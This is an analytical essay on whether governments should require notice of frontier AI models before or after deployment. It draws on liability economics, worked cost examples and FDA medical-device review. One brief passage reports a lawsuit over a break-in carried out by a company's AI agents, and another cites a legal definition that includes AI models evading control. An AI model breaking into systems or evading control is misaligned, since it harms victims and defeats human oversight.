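# Whether notice of a frontier AI model should come before or after deployment

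## Three regimes and the life of a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. A single model can write software, answer graduate-level science questions and operate a computer, whereas a narrow system does one job. A small number of companies train these models, and governments have to decide when a company must tell them about a new one. A government can forbid release until it approves the model, ask for notice beforehand and let the release go ahead unless it acts, or collect documents and incident reports at launch and afterwards. In September 2026, US Senate negotiators wanted the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

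Information that reaches an authority before a model's release can still change the release, because the developer can hold the model back, strengthen its safeguards or offer it to fewer people. A developer that learns of a flaw after release can patch it or end access, but can't undo what users have already done. However, less is known about a model before release, since much of the evidence comes from people using it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the general form of this problem the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act too early risk useless or harmful rules, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The report is describing policy towards AI as a whole, but the dilemma also applies to a single model.

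Definitions of "frontier" differ, and the difference affects timing. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable, broadly trained models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The definition includes "could" because many of the paper's proposed precautions apply before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. Possible danger is hard to write into a legal rule, so laws often use the amount of computing power used in training as a stand-in.

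For most of this debate, the relevant sense of "deployment" is making a model available to people outside the developer. Running a model inside the company that made it is internal use, whether or not the model ever goes on sale. Bengio and colleagues, however, count internal use as a form of deployment. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and concluded that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release.

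### From training plan to retirement

A model begins as a plan. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first and most costly phase of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer has to plan such a run well in advance. Notice at this point can affect how the company trains the model, how well it protects the model from theft and which tests it schedules. But there is no model to examine yet, so the developer can report only its intentions and forecasts.

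Next, the run may cross a compute threshold, a total number of arithmetic operations set by law. The threshold is often 10^26, and a law can also cover developers who have only begun training a model of that size, as Kodama and Chen explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026). Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A run of two or three months would therefore cross the threshold partway through, on a date the developer can predict.

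That predictability is the threshold's main attraction. Its weakness is that it measures only the computing power used to build the model, and capability can come from other sources. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that better data and algorithms can produce a leading model with less computing power. Bengio and colleagues add that recent gains have come increasingly from later training stages and from letting models compute for longer when answering.

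Internal use comes third. Stix and colleagues expect developers to use their most advanced systems internally first, and some of these systems may never be released. Anderljung and colleagues had already observed that companies often use models internally, and have paid testers try them, before any wide release, which blurs the line between development and deployment. By this stage, an outsider could test a working model. The model may also be doing real work, so a filing made after internal use begins is late for some purposes.

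Then the developer may give a chosen group of outside partners access to the model, before or instead of a public launch. This limited release already counts as deployment, so a duty to file "before deployment" falls due at this stage, while a duty to file "before public release" does not. According to Anderljung and colleagues, releasing models to subsets of users has been a key way of finding out what they can do. But limited release can also let a model spread beyond the chosen group. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights (the numerical parameters) of its language model LLaMa, and within a week people had posted them on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms.

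A company can release a model to the public in two ways. It can keep the model on computers it controls and offer access through a chat site or an API, or it can publish the weights so that anyone with enough hardware can run and change a copy. As Bengio and colleagues note, a developer cannot recall an open-weight model. A late filing about one therefore arrives when recall, the strongest remedy, is no longer possible.

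Models keep changing after launch. Developers retrain them, customers adapt them to special tasks, and users find better ways to prompt them. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of asking a model to reason step by step, which users found could raise its performance considerably. The model in use a year after launch may therefore differ from the one an authority read about. Retirement is the last stage, and policies often omit it. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives its top score on this point only to policies that cover data retention, model updates and the retirement of systems. For an open-weight model, retirement means little more than the end of the developer's support.

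So notice "before deployment" could mean notice when the company plans the training run, when the run crosses the threshold, or when staff start using the resulting model. These dates may be months apart. An earlier filing can influence more decisions but contain less information, so two people who both favour notice before deployment may want quite different documents.

### What the authority may do with what it learns

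The timing of notice is a separate choice from what an authority may do once notified. Arguments about early notice still tend to turn into arguments about vetoes, and people on both sides wrongly assume that notice before release must bring the power to stop it.

The second choice has at least four options, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the authority does nothing.

- **Forbid.** Silence means no. The developer has to persuade the authority.
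- **Delay.** The developer waits for a fixed time, and if the authority does nothing, the release goes ahead when the time runs out.
- **Ask a court.** The developer may release unless a judge orders otherwise, and the authority has to bring the judge its evidence.
- **Only read.** The filing gives the authority no hold over the release, though it can still prepare, warn others or use whatever general powers it has.

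*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a system in which the government's power over frontier training runs could grow, though companies would always file before training. At first, companies would only tell the government about planned runs. If risks grew, regulators might require a risk assessment before each run, perhaps a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those that operators of nuclear power plants submit. In time, the government might be able to veto particular runs because they would need a regulator's approval in advance, as rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments do.

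Anderljung and colleagues also separate the two choices. They treat reporting, which lets a regulator see what developers are doing, as a separate building block from licensing, which makes an activity unlawful without permission. They also distinguish a licence to deploy a model from a licence to develop one, so permission, like notice, can be required at more than one stage.

### Approval, advance notice and post-launch filing

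These two choices define three regimes. Under *approval*, the authority learns of the model before release, and the developer cannot lawfully release it until the authority consents. Under *advance notice*, the authority also learns of the model before release, but the developer may proceed, often after a waiting period, unless the authority acts. Under *post-launch filing*, the developer must submit documents or incident reports at or after release, and the filing itself gives the authority no chance to stop the launch.

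The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs all three regimes, because Congress has given it different powers over different products. Medical devices alone take several routes, depending on risk. For a new drug, the manufacturer must show that the product is safe and effective for its intended use, and approval means that the agency has judged the benefits to outweigh the risks. FDA experts mostly evaluate the manufacturer's own test results. An approval regime needs a standard for deciding what to approve, and that standard can vary. New tobacco products also need FDA authorisation, but the agency judges them by their effect on the health of the whole population, and it warns that authorisation does not mean a product is safe.

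Infant formula is the advance-notice case. The FDA does not approve formulas, but a manufacturer must notify it at least 90 days before marketing a new one. FDA's *Information for Infant Formula Manufacturers and Retailers* still lists this requirement. According to FDA (2006) guidance, the notice must give the formula's composition, describe any change in recipe or processing, and include assurances about nutrients and manufacturing practice. If the manufacturer omits a required element from the notice, the law treats the formula as adulterated, and the FDA can act if the formula goes on sale.

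Two details of this scheme are relevant to AI. First, the manufacturer files its plans, then files a summary of test results after first production but before sale. A developer could likewise file once before training and again when the model is finished. Second, the law defines when a changed product counts as new. A "major change", such as a new production line or a new source of protein, fat or carbohydrate, restarts the process if it could harm the formula's nutrient content. Developers update AI models often, so any notice rule for them needs a similar provision.

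Cosmetics show the third regime. According to the National Law Review, a company must list a new product with the FDA within 120 days of first marketing it. The company must also report serious adverse events within 15 business days under the 2022 statute that FDA's *Modernization of Cosmetics Regulation Act of 2022 (MoCRA)* summarises. Listing a product does not mean the FDA has approved it. FDA's *Registration & Listing of Cosmetic Product Facilities and Products* reports 1,298,361 active products as of June 30, 2026, and it is hard to see how an agency could review that many individually. Frontier models are few, so volume is a much weaker reason to choose this regime for them.

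| Regime | When the authority learns | What it may do before release | If it stays silent | Familiar example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Before release | Forbid | No release | New drugs |
| Advance notice | Before release, often with a waiting period | Examine, and delay, object or go to court where the law allows | Release goes ahead | Infant formula: notice 90 days before marketing |
| Post-launch filing | At or after release | Nothing, on the strength of the filing | Release has already happened | Cosmetics: listing within 120 days of first marketing |

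The table leaves out powers after release because they do not distinguish the regimes. The FDA can act against an unsafe product whether or not it reviewed the product first. It can order a recall of a dangerous cosmetic if the company refuses to run one, so a regime without review before release can still have a strong remedy.

Real schemes mix the types. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reviews a proposal to make CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline, so this is advance notice with a compulsory test rather than approval. The institute's criticism is that the evaluation would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. A US Senate framework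 cited in *Certified Safe* (2024) would have combined approval with reporting, by making licences depend on both testing before deployment and programmes for reporting incidents.

### Telling the public and telling an authority

A duty to publish is different from a duty to notify, and either can apply before or after release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) separates public documents, such as the system card that describes a model's abilities and safeguards, from private periodic reports to regulators. Publication lets researchers, customers and journalists check a company's account, but the company can include only what it is willing to let rivals and attackers read. A confidential report can include more, so Stix and colleagues propose sharing safety-critical details of internal systems only with cleared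 staff and relevant government agencies.

Confidential filing has drawbacks. Outsiders cannot check the filings, so their value depends on whether the authority has staff who can understand them. The filings could also be stolen, so Anderljung and colleagues advise regulators to ask only for what they clearly need and to let few people see it. Cosmetics law combines publication with confidentiality. The FDA runs a public dashboard of adverse events but withholds the brand names that companies supply when they register a factory.

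### What supporters of each regime want

Supporters of approval want the developer to carry the burden of proof while there is still time to stop a release. *Certified Safe* quotes Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, asking the US Senate for "certain guarantees of security" before deployment, and reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI also testified in favour of licensing. Anderljung and colleagues describe licensing as more preventative than penalties after the fact. They would still keep it for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate.

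Those who prefer advance notice hope to get information early without making every launch wait for an official decision. The authority has time to look, ask questions and prepare defences, but a slow or understaffed office cannot hold up a harmless model indefinitely. Some also see advance notice as a first step, since a regulator that has read filings for a few years can better judge whether it needs a veto.

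The case for filing after launch is that developers can release improvements without waiting, and regulators can respond to what a model has done in use, whereas a rule based on forecasts may guard against the wrong thing. Anderljung and colleagues, whose paper favours stronger regulation, raise some of the same concerns. They warn that rules made too early can lock in a poor understanding of the technology, entrench the largest companies and burden the research that would make models safer.

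## When economic theory favours acting before harm

The disagreement over the three regimes rests on an older question in the economics of law about when a government should control a dangerous activity before anyone gets hurt (ex ante) and when it should wait for harm and make the injurer pay (ex post). The usual ex post tool is liability, a legal duty to compensate victims. Liability also affects what firms do before an accident, because a firm that expects to pay for harm has a reason to avoid it. Economists therefore compare the two approaches as ways of making firms careful in advance, and ask which gets closer to the right amount of care.

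### Shavell's four determinants

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave the standard answer in two papers that circulated in 1983 and appeared in journals in 1984. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors that determine the choice between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) models the first three mathematically and discusses administrative cost only in a closing comment.

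Under liability the firm decides how careful to be, so liability works well when the firm knows more about the danger than the government does. In Shavell's example, a person cutting down a tree in the backyard can judge the chance of it hitting a neighbour's garage better than any authority could. Under regulation the authority decides, which is better when recognising the danger takes special expertise, as with many risks to health and the environment.

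Ability to pay matters because a firm can lose no more than it owns. A hotel fire or dam collapse can do more damage than the owner's assets would cover, and the owner loses no more from damage worth ten times its assets than from damage equal to them. Economists call such an injurer judgment-proof. A safety rule avoids this problem because the owner has to comply before starting operations.

Someone who causes harm may also never be sued. The cause can be hard to identify: a person's lung cancer might come from the workplace, from medical X-rays or from natural causes. Some harm appears only after many years, and some is spread across so many people that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile.

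Shavell argues that liability tends to cost less to administer than regulation, because courts get involved only after harm, whereas a regulator has to check firms that would never have hurt anyone. If proper care removed a risk completely, a liability system would cost nothing to run.

Shavell argued that existing law roughly follows this pattern, leaving everyday accidents to the courts and regulating large hazards to health or the environment. He called the fit very approximate, because interest groups also influence what governments regulate.

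### The model

Each firm in the model chooses an amount *x* to spend on care. More care lowers the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. If an accident happens, it does harm *h*, which differs between firms. Society wants each firm to minimise the total of care and expected harm:

*x + p(x)h*

A firm under liability does a different sum. It pays the smaller of the harm and its assets, *y*, and it pays only if someone sues, which happens with probability *q*. So it minimises

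*x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*

If the firm is certain to be sued and can pay for all the harm, the two expressions are equal and the firm takes the right amount of care. Otherwise the firm counts only part of the harm and takes too little care.

The regulator knows how harm varies across firms but can't tell which firm is which, so it has to set one standard for all of them. The best single standard is the level of care that suits a firm of average harm. It makes less dangerous firms spend too much on care and lets more dangerous ones spend too little. Liability works less well when firms have fewer assets or are less likely to be sued, and a uniform standard works less well when firms differ more in the harm they could cause, so either can be the better policy.

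For an AI developer, care would include safety testing, stronger safeguards and better protection against theft of the model. It would also include delaying release, which may be the most expensive precaution when rivals are about to launch.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer is about to release a model. The numbers in this example are invented, and all amounts are in millions of dollars. The developer can spend 0, 20 or 60 on care, which gives an accident probability of 10%, 5% or 1% respectively. An accident would cause harm of either 500 or 2,000. Both levels of harm are equally likely across models, and only the developer knows which applies to its model. The table adds the cost of care to the expected harm.

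| Care | Chance of accident | Total if harm is 500 | Total if harm is 2,000 | Total at the average harm, 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 + 50 = 50 | 0 + 200 = 200 | 0 + 125 = 125 |
| 20 | 5% | 20 + 25 = 45 | 20 + 100 = 120 | 20 + 62.5 = 82.5 |
| 60 | 1% | 60 + 5 = 65 | 60 + 20 = 80 | 60 + 12.5 = 72.5 |

The ideal level of care is 20 for the low-harm model, which gives a total of 45, and 60 for the high-harm model, which gives a total of 80. The two totals average 62.5.

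Now suppose the law relies on liability, and the developer is certain to be sued and has assets of 500. Whichever model it has, the most it can lose in an accident is 500. It therefore compares the totals in the low-harm column, 50, 45 and 65, and chooses to spend 20. This is the best choice for the low-harm model, but for the high-harm model it leads to a total cost of 120 when 80 was possible. The average total cost is (45 + 120) / 2 = 82.5, which is 20 more than the ideal.

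A regulator that can't tell the models apart uses the last column and requires 60. The high-harm model now gets the right care, but the low-harm developer spends 60 when 20 would have been enough, at a total cost of 65. The average total cost is (65 + 80) / 2 = 72.5, a loss of 10.

If the developer truthfully tells the regulator before release which type of model it has, the regulator can demand 20 for one type and 60 for the other. The average cost then falls to the ideal 62.5, so the notice saves 10 per model compared with the uniform rule.

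If the chance of a suit is halved, a developer facing liability alone expects to pay 250 after an accident. Its expected cost is 0 + 25 = 25 with care of 0, 20 + 12.5 = 32.5 with care of 20, and 60 + 2.5 = 62.5 with care of 60, so it spends nothing on care, whichever model it has. The average social cost rises to (50 + 200) / 2 = 125, and the loss against the ideal rises from 20 to 62.5. The uniform rule costs the same as before because compliance doesn't depend on anyone suing.

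| Arrangement | Care, harm of 500 | Care, harm of 2,000 | Average cost | Loss against the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability, suit certain | 20 | 20 | 82.5 | 20 |
| Liability, chance of suit one half | 0 | 0 | 125 | 62.5 |
| Uniform rule | 60 | 60 | 72.5 | 10 |
| Rule fitted by truthful notice | 20 | 60 | 62.5 | 0 |

### What the notice is worth

The figure of 10 is a ceiling because it leaves out the costs of writing the notice, reading it, and any delay this causes to a harmless release. If these costs exceed 10 per model, the uniform rule is better.

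The regulator also has to classify models correctly from the notices it receives. Suppose it misclassifies a model with probability *e*. Misclassifying a low-harm model wastes 20, and misclassifying a high-harm model adds 40 to the total cost. The average loss is (20 + 40)/2 × *e*, or 30*e*. That is below the uniform rule's loss of 10 only when *e* is below one third, so a regulator that misclassifies more than one model in three would do better to ignore the notices and demand 60 from every developer.

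A fitted rule also relies on developers reporting truthfully. Under such a rule, a high-harm developer with assets of 500 expects to pay 60 + 5 = 65 if it tells the truth and 20 + 25 = 45 if it passes its model off as low-harm, so lying saves it 20. To deter the lie, the expected penalty for a false notice has to exceed 20. If the regulator catches one lie in four, the fine therefore has to exceed 80. California's frontier AI law, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, caps the civil penalty for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk at $1 million per violation. In this example, a fine of that size would be too small to deter lying even if the regulator caught every lie. A real developer would also consider its reputation and its relations with the government, which are harder to quantify.

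The figure of 10 also rests on the assumption that the notice arrives before the developer decides how much to spend on care. If the notice comes later, how much it can still achieve depends on whether the developer can undo the release.

Notice adds nothing when developers have assets above 1,000 and are certain to be sued, because liability alone then brings both types to the ideal. Moving from 20 to 60 costs the developer 40 and cuts the chance of an accident by four percentage points, so it is worth doing if the developer expects to lose more than 1,000 in an accident. The economic argument for early notice therefore depends on liability failing, either because the developer can't pay or because it may not have to.

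### Preventing the act, punishing the act, punishing the harm

*Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) describes three stages at which the law can intervene. The state can prevent an act, as when it fences off a reservoir or denies a nuclear plant permission to operate. It can punish a dangerous act whether or not harm follows, as when it fines a hotel for having no sprinklers. Or it can wait until harm occurs and then impose a sanction. This analysis follows the outline of *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993), which sorted legal methods by type of sanction, stage of intervention and who brings the action.

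The middle option, a sanction for the act itself, matters here because a firm too poor to pay for a disaster may still be able to pay a fine. In Shavell's example, an act brings a person a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, which exceeds the benefit, so the act is socially undesirable. If the law imposes sanctions only after harm, it deters only people with assets of at least 500, because 10% of 500 is 50. If a sanction for the act is certain, it deters anyone with assets of at least 50.

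A fine for releasing a model without the required tests, or for filing a false notice, is a sanction of this kind. In the worked example, a developer with assets of 500 could not pay for harm of 2,000, but it could pay a fine of 80. This is a reason to attach penalties to the notice rather than rely on what a court might award after a catastrophe.

Requiring approval before an act is a form of prevention. Shavell favours prevention where sanctions are weak and the state knows enough to say that the act is dangerous. If the state knows little, waiting has an advantage, because harm is itself evidence of danger. He discusses injunctions, which are court orders to stop an activity, in similar terms. They suit nuisances such as noise partly because the activity is continuing and the court can see its effects so far. A new AI model has no such record, so an authority that wants a court to stop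 a release needs other evidence, and the developer's notice is an obvious source.

Regulators must also choose which acts to regulate. According to Shavell, fire codes cover exits and sprinklers, which an inspector can check and whose benefits are fairly clear, but usually leave out details such as how much wood a hotel keeps in its basement. Donald Wittman's *Prior Regulation versus Post Liability* (1977) draws a related distinction between monitoring the inputs to an accident and monitoring its output, and the choice depends largely on what each costs to observe. Computing power, completed tests and security measures are inputs that an authority can check before release, though some may be poor guides to eventual harm. A rule that a developer must run a certain test is easy to enforce, but a model can pass the test and still be dangerous.

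### Why rules and liability can work together

In Shavell's model, a firm can also face both a minimum standard and liability. It then takes the level of care that the standard requires or the level that the threat of a lawsuit would lead it to choose, whichever is higher. The best standard is generally lower than it would be without liability, because a lower standard wastes less money at safe firms and liability still pushes the more dangerous firms above the minimum.

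A change to the worked example shows how. Suppose the developer has ample assets and a 60% chance of being sued. With a low-harm model, it expects to pay 300 after an accident, so it spends nothing on care (a total expected cost of 30, against 35 for the middle option). With a high-harm model, it expects to pay 1,200, so it spends 60 (72 against 80). Only the low-harm developer takes too little care. A minimum of 20 corrects this without affecting the high-harm developer, so both take the ideal level of care. The regulator needs no notice to achieve this, and it can set the minimum at a third of the 60 it would have required without liability.

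In Shavell's example, the harm that firms might cause is spread evenly from $10,000 to $100,000. If regulation is used alone, the best standard requires $86.12 of care. If firms have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of suit, liability alone beats that standard, and the best combination sets the minimum at $70. With $70,000 in assets and a 65% chance of suit, the best minimum rises to $76. With $60,000 and 50%, liability is too weak to push any firm above the minimum, and the best standard is again $86.12. Combining the two then has no advantage over regulation alone, so the argument for joint use fails when firms are judgment-proof enough.

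*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987; revised version published 1990) gives another reason for combining liability with regulation. The firm in its model can pay for any harm it causes and is always sued, but it can't predict how the court will rule. Under the negligence rule studied, the firm pays only if the court decides that it took too little care. It therefore chooses the 
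level of care *x* that minimises the cost of care plus the expected cost of accidents times the chance that the court finds its care inadequate, or *C(x) + A(x)R(x)*.

More care reduces the cost of accidents, but this firm counts that saving only to the extent that it expects to lose in court, so the incentive is too weak. More care also lowers the firm's chance of losing, which can push it to spend too much on care. When the firm has little idea how much care the court will require, a bit more care barely changes its chance of losing. That leaves mainly the first, weak incentive, so the firm takes too little care. Kolstad and his co-authors give genetic engineering as an example of a new technology with this kind of uncertainty.

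Frontier AI has the same problem, since courts have had little chance to decide what counts as reasonable care in releasing a model. In the high-harm example, the right level of care is 60. If the developer thinks there is a 40% chance that a court would find care of 20 inadequate, and a 20% chance that it would find care of 60 inadequate, then care of 20 costs it 20 + 0.4 × 100 = 60, and care of 60 costs it 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 64. It chooses 20, even though it can pay in full and would certainly be sued. A safety standard set before release can correct this. As in Shavell's model, the standard should usually be lower than if there were no liability.

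Shavell notes that a firm that complies with regulations can generally still be held liable. His model supports this principle, because liability is what makes dangerous firms exceed the minimum standard. Schwartzstein and Shleifer are more sympathetic to protecting firms that comply. They argue that courts make errors and that the risk of error discourages firms from entering the market and innovating, which is a loss when innovation benefits society more than it benefits the innovator. In their theory, a government gathers some information about a firm's riskiness beforehand and sets a standard. Meeting that standard should sometimes rule out liability and sometimes only reduce the penalty. Their argument is stronger when the standard is better, and the standards for frontier models are new. SB 53 leaves a developer's other legal obligations in place.

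### The determinants applied to frontier developers

Developers train the models, run the tests and keep the usage records, so they know far more about a particular model than any agency does. This favours liability under Shavell's reasoning. Their advantage is smaller when they don't know what the model can do, which is common at launch. Governments also know some things that developers don't, such as classified details of what would help someone make a biological weapon.

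An extension of Shavell's model covers this kind of divided knowledge by splitting harm into two parts, one known only to the firm and the other only to the regulator. In his numerical example, firms expect the regulator's part to be $10,000. If it is actually zero, liability alone makes firms careful enough and the best standard is zero. If it is $10,000, the best standard alongside liability is $70 of care, and if it is $20,000, the standard rises to $81. So the case for a rule is stronger when the regulator knows of a danger that firms underestimate. Shavell assumes that the regulator can't tell firms what it knows because the information may be too technical to convey, and secrecy would have the same effect for information about weapons.

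Whether a developer can pay for a harm depends on the size of the harm. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident has to involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A fall in share prices doesn't count as damage.

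The largest developers could pay for harm at that $1 billion threshold. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), so $1 billion is between five and six days of its revenue. But SB 53 calls a frontier developer "large" once its annual revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million, and for a developer just over that line, $1 billion is about two years of revenue.

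Harm can also far exceed the threshold. If a developer could pay $100 billion and a pandemic did $2 trillion of damage, the developer would take into account only five cents of each dollar of harm. Market value is a poor guide to what victims could collect. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), reported a share sale that valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. That value rests on expected profits, and a catastrophe traced to the company's model would destroy much of it just when victims needed the money. The Fortune report also gives an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, so other creditors might compete with the victims.

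A developer's chance of escaping a lawsuit depends on how the harm happens. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer may hold records linking it to an attack, but the victim may not know they exist. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on private hardware, there may be no records at all. An attacker may also have used several models along with ordinary websites, and a court would have to decide how much each contributed. Harm to a large, identifiable victim is easier to pursue. Public authorities can also sue, as California did in November 2026, when it sued OpenAI over a break-in by the company's AI agents.

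The evidence on administrative cost is mixed. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* argues that liability is better for very unlikely events, since writing and enforcing rules is slow and expensive. An AI catastrophe in any one year may be that unlikely. But the same chapter favours regulation when companies are too poor to pay for the injuries they cause, and nobody could pay for the rarest AI disasters. Frontier models are few enough to review one by one, but each review may still need scarce experts and a lot of computing power.

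The four determinants therefore don't all favour one regime. Liability gives a developer a reason to act on what it knows when the developer can pay for the harm and a court can trace it, so compulsory notice adds less in those cases. If the harm would cost trillions, or its source is hard to establish, the developer's knowledge is of little use to society unless the developer has some other reason to act on it or share it.

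### Liability with punitive damages or insurance

Some scholars would rather fix liability law than rely on rules made in advance. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, makes the best-known case for this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Weil favours strict liability for harm from dangerous AI systems, under which the developer pays even if it was careful, so a court doesn't have to decide how much testing was enough. Weil also proposes compulsory insurance, and punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse.

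American courts generally impose strict liability only when an activity is both dangerous and uncommon, and a developer could argue that using AI is now as common as driving. Shavell (2024), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts should drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon, because it exempts common activities however dangerous they are. Dropping it would remove one obstacle to Weil's proposal.

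There is also a fairness argument, which the models of care leave out. A reader of the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional pointed out in a comment that a bystander has no contract with the developer. If the developer's carelessness injures the bystander and the developer is not liable, an innocent person bears the loss.

Punitive damages are sums beyond compensation, and economists have long proposed them to make up for a low chance of suit. If only half of injurers face suit, doubling the damages restores the right expected payment. In the worked example, doubling is effective for a developer with assets above 2,000, but it does nothing for one with assets of 500, which would already lose everything to compensatory damages alone.

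Weil's version is meant for that problem. Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $2 trillion in harm, which no one could compensate, and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller, related accident with $100 million in harm. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $200 million. If the smaller accident occurs, a court could charge the developer for the catastrophic risk by adding $200 million / 0.01 = $20 billion in punitive damages. The developer then expects to pay $201 million, which equals the total expected harm. A developer able to pay about $20 billion would therefore take the right amount of care over a $2 trillion risk.

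This is ingenious, but if the first serious accident is the catastrophe, no court will have collected anything in time. The court also has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, counts it as a strength of liability that the state need not estimate expected harm, because injurers pay for the harm they do. Weil's punitive damages lose that strength, because the court faces much the same forecasting problem as a regulator. The size of the award is also a legal obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution, and the award in this example is 200 times.

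Governments might also fail to impose the penalties they threaten. A penalty that was useful as a threat may look unattractive once the harm is done, a problem economists call time inconsistency. *In Praise of Some Ex Post Regulation* (2016) responds to Galle, a scholar who favours ex ante regulation partly because of this problem. A government that depends on a developer for defence or for its economy might well hesitate to let a judgment bankrupt that developer.

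The same article also discusses mandatory liability insurance, which addresses ability to pay more directly. Under such a rule, the earlier developer with a high-harm model and assets of 500 would have to buy cover for the full 2,000. If the insurer can observe the danger and the developer's care, and charges the expected payout, the premium is 100 when the developer spends 20 on care and 20 when it spends 60. The total is then 120 with care of 20 and 80 with care of 60, so the developer chooses 60, the ideal level. It would never buy this cover voluntarily, because its total expected cost without insurance is only 45.

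An insurer that can't observe care has to charge the same premium whatever the developer does. A fully insured developer would then spend nothing on care, and the average cost would be 125, higher than the 82.5 under liability without insurance. Insurers also have limited assets, so they could cover a billion-dollar accident far more easily than a trillion-dollar one. To set a price for the accidents it could cover, an insurer has to know before release what a model can do and how well the developer has tested and protected it. A developer under compulsory insurance would therefore still have to describe its model to an outsider before launch, though the outsider would be a private company.

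## What medical device recalls show about review before sale

Medical devices are a good place to study whether review before sale helps. The FDA reviews some devices strictly, some lightly and some not at all, and it keeps public records of recalls, so researchers can compare devices that went through different amounts of review.

Most devices with dangerous faults went through the lighter review, but a strictly reviewed device is several times as likely to be recalled. These results seem to contradict each other, and neither is a sound argument for or against strict review. Anyone who compares incident figures for AI models under different rules will face the same problem.

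### How a device reaches the US market

US law sorts devices into three classes by risk. *Bridging the Regulatory Divide* (2025) gives bandages as an example of Class I, and CT scanners and infusion pumps as examples of Class II. It also lists the general controls for every class, such as good manufacturing practice, accurate labels and reports of adverse events. Class II devices need special controls as well, which may include a patient registry. Class III contains the riskiest devices, such as implantable pacemakers.

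A new Class III device normally needs premarket approval, or PMA. The company has to give the FDA reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, which usually requires a clinical trial. FDA staff have 45 days to decide whether an application is complete enough to review. The review period is 180 days, though *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices* notes that reviews generally take longer. FDA's *PMA Approvals* describes an approval as, in effect, a private licence to market that device.

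Most Class II devices take an easier route called 510(k), named after a section of the statute. The company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market. Laboratory tests and a written comparison are often enough. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, cites a survey of 204 mostly young companies in which this route cost an average of $24 million, compared with $75 million for PMA.

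A 510(k) submission is legally a premarket notification, and *21 CFR 807 Subpart E* requires it at least 90 days before marketing. Unlike the maker of a new infant formula, though, a device maker may not sell until FDA issues an order clearing the device (FDA, *The 510(k) Program*, 2014). So 510(k) is a form of approval, with a lighter burden of proof than premarket approval (PMA). Studies comparing the two therefore can't show how well advance notice works when the authority has no veto.

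Substantial equivalence is also a relative standard. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* points out that a finding of equivalence supports only the conclusion that a device adds no new hazards and works at least as well as its predicate. If the predicate is dangerous, the new device may be too. Small differences can add up over a chain of clearances until the latest device has little in common with the original.

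A new kind of device with no predicate starts in Class III by default, even if it poses little risk. Since 1997, its maker has been able to ask for Class I or II instead, through a route called De Novo. The FDA then judges the device's safety and effectiveness directly, and later products can use it as a predicate. The law exempts many low-risk devices from review, but their makers generally still register their facilities and follow the general controls.

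### What counts as a recall

Some recalls leave the product on the market. Cardiovascular Business' *Most recalled cardiovascular devices gained FDA approval* distinguishes removals from corrections, in which the company repairs, adjusts or relabels the device. Companies start most recalls voluntarily, but the FDA can order one if a company fails to withdraw a dangerous device.

The FDA grades recalls by the harm the fault could do. Class I covers faults that could cause serious injury or death, Class II covers temporary or reversible harm, and Class III covers the least serious problems. This numbering runs the opposite way from the device classes, where Class III is the most dangerous. From here on, "high-risk recall" means a Class I recall.

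### Why shares and rates point in opposite directions

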